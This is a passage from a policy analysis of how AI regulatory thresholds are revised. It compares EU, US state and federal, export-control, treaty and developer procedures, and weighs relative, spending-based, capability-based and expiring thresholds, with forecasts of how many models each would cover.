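Developers should probably keep the power to add capabilities and tighten thresholds immediately, because delay would only increase the danger. Removing a capability or relaxing a threshold can usually wait a month without much harm to the company. Legislators could require public notice before such a change takes effect and forbid a company from applying it to a model it is already testing. An outside assessor with access to the unpublished tests could also review findings that a model fell just short of a threshold. Anthropic's Trust can now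 request a review of the company's risk reports, but the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and SB 53 gives regulators no equivalent power.

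## How the updating procedures compare

In nearly every case, the existing threshold or list stays in force if nobody acts. The procedures differ more in who can change it, what prompts a review and how long a change takes.

| Case | What can change | Who decides | What triggers a review | Shortest time the procedure allows | Time an actual revision took | What applies if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
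| EU compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Commission's view that a change is necessary | Up to 6 months after adoption, less if both waive objections early | None yet; France's request was 22 months old in November 2026 | 10^25 stays |
| EU lists | High-risk uses; banned practices | Commission for uses; Parliament and the Council for bans | Yearly review | Uses: as above. Bans: no fixed minimum | Uses: none yet. New ban: just over 8 months from proposal to entry into force | Old lists stay |
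| State laws (California) | Definitions of models and developers | Legislature and governor | Yearly recommendation, from January 2027 | No fixed minimum, but it takes a new law | None yet | 10^26 operations and $500 million stay |
| US federal thresholds, 2023–2025 | Reporting thresholds | Secretary of Commerce | "As needed on a regular basis" | Several months with public comment | Never finished; Trump revoked the order after nearly 15 months | Interim thresholds stayed until then |
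| Chip export controls | Performance limits and licence terms | BIS, often at the White House's direction | No fixed trigger | Same day | 3 to 37 months | Old limits stay |
| Existing treaties (chemical weapons) | Schedules of chemicals | Member states | A member's proposal | About 12 months on the standard timetable | 27 months from the Salisbury poisoning, 20 from the first proposal | Old schedules stay, and so does the general ban |
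| Draft AI treaty | Training limit of 10^24 FLOP | Technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Evidence that the limit is too high or too low | Same day, for 30 days | Not in force | Old limit stays or returns |
| Developers' policies | Capability thresholds | Company leadership | Yearly review at OpenAI, or the company's own choice | Same day | Anthropic: four revisions in under 5 months. OpenAI: none in 19 months | Old thresholds stay |

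The shortest time a procedure allows does not reliably predict how long a revision takes. BIS can change a chip limit in a day but took 37 months to deal with rented computing. The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law but apparently has not, while Parliament and the Council passed a new ban in just over eight months. Much of the delay comes before the formal procedure starts. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets deadlines for most steps, but governments took seven months after the Salisbury poisoning to make the first proposal.

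### Revision times and the speed of AI progress

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (using METR's measurements) and Anthropic each estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double nearly seven times in the 27 months between the Salisbury poisoning and the new chemical schedules, growing from one hour to more than 100. It would double twice in the time taken for the EU's new ban, and five and a half times in the 22 months after France's request.

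Training compute grows more slowly, but Ansari estimates that it doubles about every six months for frontier systems. At that rate, the largest training runs would have become almost 13 times bigger in the 22 months after France's request.

Task length is a rough guide to how far models have changed since a threshold was set, but it doesn't measure risk. Being able to do a week of bookkeeping unaided doesn't make a model dangerous, but giving a short answer that corrects one mistake in making a weapon could. METR's usual standard is success in half of attempts, but a criminal who can try a hundred times may need a much lower success rate, and a group with only one chance may need a higher one. Access to the model, its safeguards and the strength of the target's defences all affect risk without changing task length. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the trend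 may not hold for the newest models.

### Why revisions are late

Officials tend to act when they have a deadline. Commerce sent out its first survey two days before a 90-day deadline, and the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days before the duties it postponed would have begun. The Commission's duty to update the compute threshold "when necessary" and Commerce's duty to update its own "as needed" had no deadlines, and neither produced a new number. Even with a deadline, a duty to review is weaker than a duty to decide. The Commission's first yearly review of high-risk uses was late and led to no amendment.

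People who agree that a threshold is out of date may still disagree about which way to move it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says compute thresholds are meant to rise, so that they affect only a few frontier systems. Barnett's ban would need a threshold that falls. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that neither raising a threshold nor keeping it works. If officials raise it with the frontier, smaller companies soon reach the same capabilities while staying below it, and if officials leave it alone, it eventually covers much of the industry. Such disagreement favors the existing number, because someone who wants 10^24 and someone who wants 10^26 may both prefer 10^25 to the other's proposal.

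Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests using test results to decide when to raise a threshold. Regulators would set the threshold just above current models, test every model that crossed it, and raise it if they found nothing dangerous. This is a sensible rule for raising thresholds, but the essay deliberately leaves open whether they should eventually be lowered as efficiency improves.

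The evidence is often too weak to settle these arguments. Estimates of efficiency gains vary widely, as do forecasts of how many models will exceed the EU threshold. Officials also depend on companies for much of their information. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the US has an independent technical way to check whether developers report their training compute accurately or disclose every large run.

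A veto can stop a change even when most governments accept the evidence for it. Any single member can block a change to the Wassenaar lists indefinitely, whereas Russia could only delay the new chemical schedules because other states could have outvoted it. The draft AI treaty would give both the United States and China a veto.

Fear of reopening a law explains some delays but not all of them. Once a bill to amend a law is introduced, others can add their own amendments, as the Digital Omnibus showed, so there is good reason to be cautious about legislation. But this doesn't explain why the EU's compute threshold hasn't changed, because a delegated act could change the number without reopening the rest of the Act.

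American agencies face further delays after they decide to act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) estimates that an agency needs several months to several years to publish a proposed rule, take comments and issue a final version. White House review of a significant rule typically adds several months. Agencies can skip some steps for "good cause", as BIS did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait before some of its chip controls took effect. Congress can also shorten the comment period or set a deadline for the final rule.

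### What slow procedures protect

Companies plan training runs, staff and budgets months ahead, which they can't do if the rules might change at any time. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that legislators set fixed new dates for the high-risk duties instead of tying them to the completion of technical standards, so companies shouldn't count on another extension. Decisions without published criteria are much less predictable. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from an American advocacy group, claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on unspecified grounds. If so, a developer can't know whether it will be allowed to release its next model.

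Slower procedures also let outsiders check what officials are doing. The Institute for Law & AI notes that public comments can give an agency useful information and make it more accountable. BIS did not invite public comments before it loosened its policy on the H200.

A power to change rules quickly also helps anyone who wants an exemption. The US government raised the limit on computer exports in 2002 after an industry group asked it to, and California's legislators raised SB 53's proposed revenue threshold partly to satisfy opponents. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no outside standard prevented this. ARI is campaigning for a federal law, but Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause is an example of such a retreat. All these examples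 involve looser rules, so they are a better argument against quick exemptions than against quick tightening.

### Testing designs on two models

Since revisions are so often late, a threshold that needs fewer of them would be valuable. Suppose a large company trains a model with just over 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and training then becomes three times as efficient every year, so that in 2028 a small company trains an equally capable model with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. In 2028, a rule aimed at that level of capability should cover both models, while a rule aimed at the frontier should cover neither, because both are well behind it. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP suits neither purpose, because it covers the old model and misses the new one.

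| Design | Does it cover the small company's new model? | Does it cover the large company's old model in 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run | No | No, if the largest run has passed about 10^27 |
| Performance within a year of the best models | No | No |
| Developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | No | Only if the developer still spends that much |
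| Broad duty to prevent foreseeable harm, with examples | Yes, if harm is foreseeable | Yes, on the same terms |
| More than 10^26 FLOP, or equivalent capability | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10^26 FLOP, and a training cost above $100 million | No | Only if training cost that much |
| Unfamiliar to regulators | Yes, until they understand it | No, once they understand it |

A small company could fine-tune or expand an existing model, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, so it wouldn't need a more efficient way to train from scratch.

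### Relative thresholds and the forecast to 2028

A relative threshold moves with the frontier, so regulators don't have to make a new decision each time. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that Britain could regulate any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model at the time. The 2025 American control on model weights also used a moving limit, but the government never enforced the control.

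Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models fixed and relative thresholds would cover. They made the forecast in April 2025, in four steps:

1. They projected the total computing power used for AI, with median growth of about 4.1-fold a year. This combines a detailed estimate of 3.4-fold with a historical rate of 6.3-fold, and gives the first three times as much weight.
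2. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They assumed that the largest training run each year would take between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total.

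They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
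| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals and the third counts only new models, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Subtracting the 2027 medians from the 2028 medians gives roughly 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028 and 34 above 10^26, compared with 15 for the relative threshold. That is still a large difference for an office with a few dozen staff.

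The relative count stays steady because the largest run and the total grow together. Suppose the largest run takes 20% of a year's training compute. Models within a factor of ten of it take 90% between them, and their average size is 30% of the largest. The number of such models is:

0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3) = 15

If training compute quadruples the next year and developers divide it among runs in the same way, each run uses four times as much compute and there are still 15 runs.

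Kumar and Manning checked their method against model counts from 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within their 90% intervals. This gives the method limited support, because they had taken the pattern of model sizes from data that included those years, and some intervals were wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54. Their database covers only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. It also includes models released only outside the EU or the US, which those governments might not regulate.

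Covering a steady number of models is convenient for regulators, but it doesn't ensure that the rule covers the right ones. If one company trained a model with 20 times as much compute as any rival, a rule covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would exempt every rival's model at once, even though they would be as capable as before.

Relative thresholds can use performance instead of compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. This definition would cover a small company that caught up with the leaders, while a relative compute threshold might not. The definition would still miss the small company in the example, whose model is three years behind but as capable as one that regulators once thought worth covering.

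The AI developer Cohere made a similar proposal in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which suggests covering models in the top percentiles of regularly updated benchmarks, with separate rankings for language models and other types. But the number of models covered would depend on how many are ranked. The top 5% of 200 models is 10, but if developers add 800 weak models, the top 5% becomes 50. Someone also has to keep the benchmarks current, so part of the updating work moves from the threshold to the benchmarks.

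*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) draws another argument for moving thresholds from banking, where regulators found that fixed thresholds encourage companies to stay just below them. It argues that AI companies would have more trouble timing releases around a moving threshold. Its proposed rules would tighten when capabilities were rising fast and relax in calmer periods. A public index would indicate when to tighten. The regulator could depart from the index but would have to respond to it publicly, which would make inaction harder to hide. However, an unpredictable threshold would also make planning harder for honest companies.

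### Thresholds based on the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of individual models. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They expect such a threshold to need far fewer revisions, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models, and legislators can follow budgets more easily.

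This approach also avoids difficult questions about counting compute, such as whether to include compute used to repeat work after a training run fails, to test methods that turn out not to help, or to keep training a model after release. States could answer these questions differently and so disagree about the same model. A spending threshold raises its own accounting questions, such as how much of a cloud company's research budget counts as AI, but courts and auditors have more experience with those.

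The main advantage is that a large company's smaller models are no longer exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The rules they propose could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as stolen research secrets or employees who sabotage safety systems.

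A company might try to stay under a threshold by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Ball's earlier essay also argued for regulating by size because companies generally want to grow, whereas they have a strong incentive to reduce the compute they pay for. This reasoning supports a threshold based on revenue or assets better than one based on research spending, which is also a cost.

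Others prefer to keep compute as a measure. Arnold and Bernardo favour combining it with other measures rather than basing thresholds on the developer. Transformer argues that spending on a model tracks its performance less closely than training compute does. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that a compute threshold already exempts smaller developers. Fewer of them will stay exempt as computing gets cheaper, but a spending threshold would preserve the exemption.

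Small, efficient developers are the hardest case for Ball and Ramakrishnan. They accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good way to regulate those models. They still think the leading companies would need rules of their own. That seems right, but it means a spending threshold is only a partial solution, and someone would still have to decide when dangerous capabilities had spread far enough to require another solution.

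### Broad duties, combined triggers and expiry dates

A broad duty with an illustrative list needs less updating, because a new danger can fall under the duty before anyone adds it to the list. The general ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, covered Novichok agents before they were listed. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, favour principles over fixed technical categories and want the EU's AI Office to reconsider its use of compute thresholds. They acknowledge that principles require more guidance from regulators to reduce legal uncertainty. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project but had no responsibility for its contents.

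Small developers would have the most trouble with that uncertainty, because they would have to judge whether harm was foreseeable, probably without specialist staff. Transformer argues that if compute thresholds were abandoned altogether, regulators would have to require expensive tests of thousands of models that almost certainly pose no danger. A broad duty therefore seems better suited to punishing recklessness than to deciding who must file reports or run tests.

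Adding a second trigger to a rule widens its coverage if a model has to meet only one of them, and narrows it if a model has to meet both. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. Efficiency gains could not have moved models out of that definition, because it compared them with a fixed level of ability. But ability is harder to measure than compute, and in 2028 a developer would have had to compare its model with systems that were four years old.

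The final version replaced the capability test with a $100 million cost threshold, which a model had to exceed in addition to the compute threshold, so the bill no longer covered small, highly capable models. The bill text quoted by the Institute for Law & AI shows that a state agency could still have reset the compute thresholds from 2027. Arnold and Bernardo mistakenly thought the final draft had dropped this power.

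Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a capability test can also discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, since they become subject to the law only if they find one. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to test any model above a fairly low compute threshold, whatever they expect to find.

The Institute for Law & AI describes a less familiar design, which covers models that regulators don't yet understand. A model would leave the "frontier" category once officials knew its capabilities and risks. American law treats chemicals similarly. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States, and anything not on it counts as new. The AI design handles old models well and can cover a new one of any size. But someone has to decide how similar a model must be to a familiar one to count as understood,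 and a slow regulator would leave harmless models under the stricter rules for longer.

An expiry date could force a review, but its effect depends on what happens if officials miss it. If companies' duties end when the threshold expires, opponents of the law can get their way by delaying the review. If the old threshold stays in force, missing the date has no legal effect. A better version would set the replacement in advance, for example by cutting the threshold to a third of its previous value each year unless officials chose another number. Starting from 10^26 in 2025, the threshold would fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2028, just low enough to cover the small company's model in the example. It would also cover many inefficient models that never had the same ability.

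Coverage of individual models could expire too. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model that has fallen out of use, or that has been available for months without adding materially to a particular risk. The exemption could be automatic or require a regulator's approval. Legislators could then keep a low threshold for new models without regulating every old one indefinitely, which they could not do by changing the threshold alone.

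### Legal limits on delegation

Some of these designs would need new legislation even where officials can already change a number. The EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, so the Commission can use delegated acts only for non-essential ones. Changing 10^25 to 10^26 is within the power legislators gave it, but replacing compute with company spending probably would not be. The Institute for Law & AI explained in 2024 that the US Congress can delegate rulemaking if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test that courts have usually found easy to satisfy. Two other doctrines cause more difficulty. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision that year, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress for decisions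 of great economic or political significance. Congress can avoid much of the risk by expressly telling an agency to define "frontier model" and update the definition. But if a law mentions only a compute number, the agency may not be able to switch to a capability test when compute stops being a useful measure.
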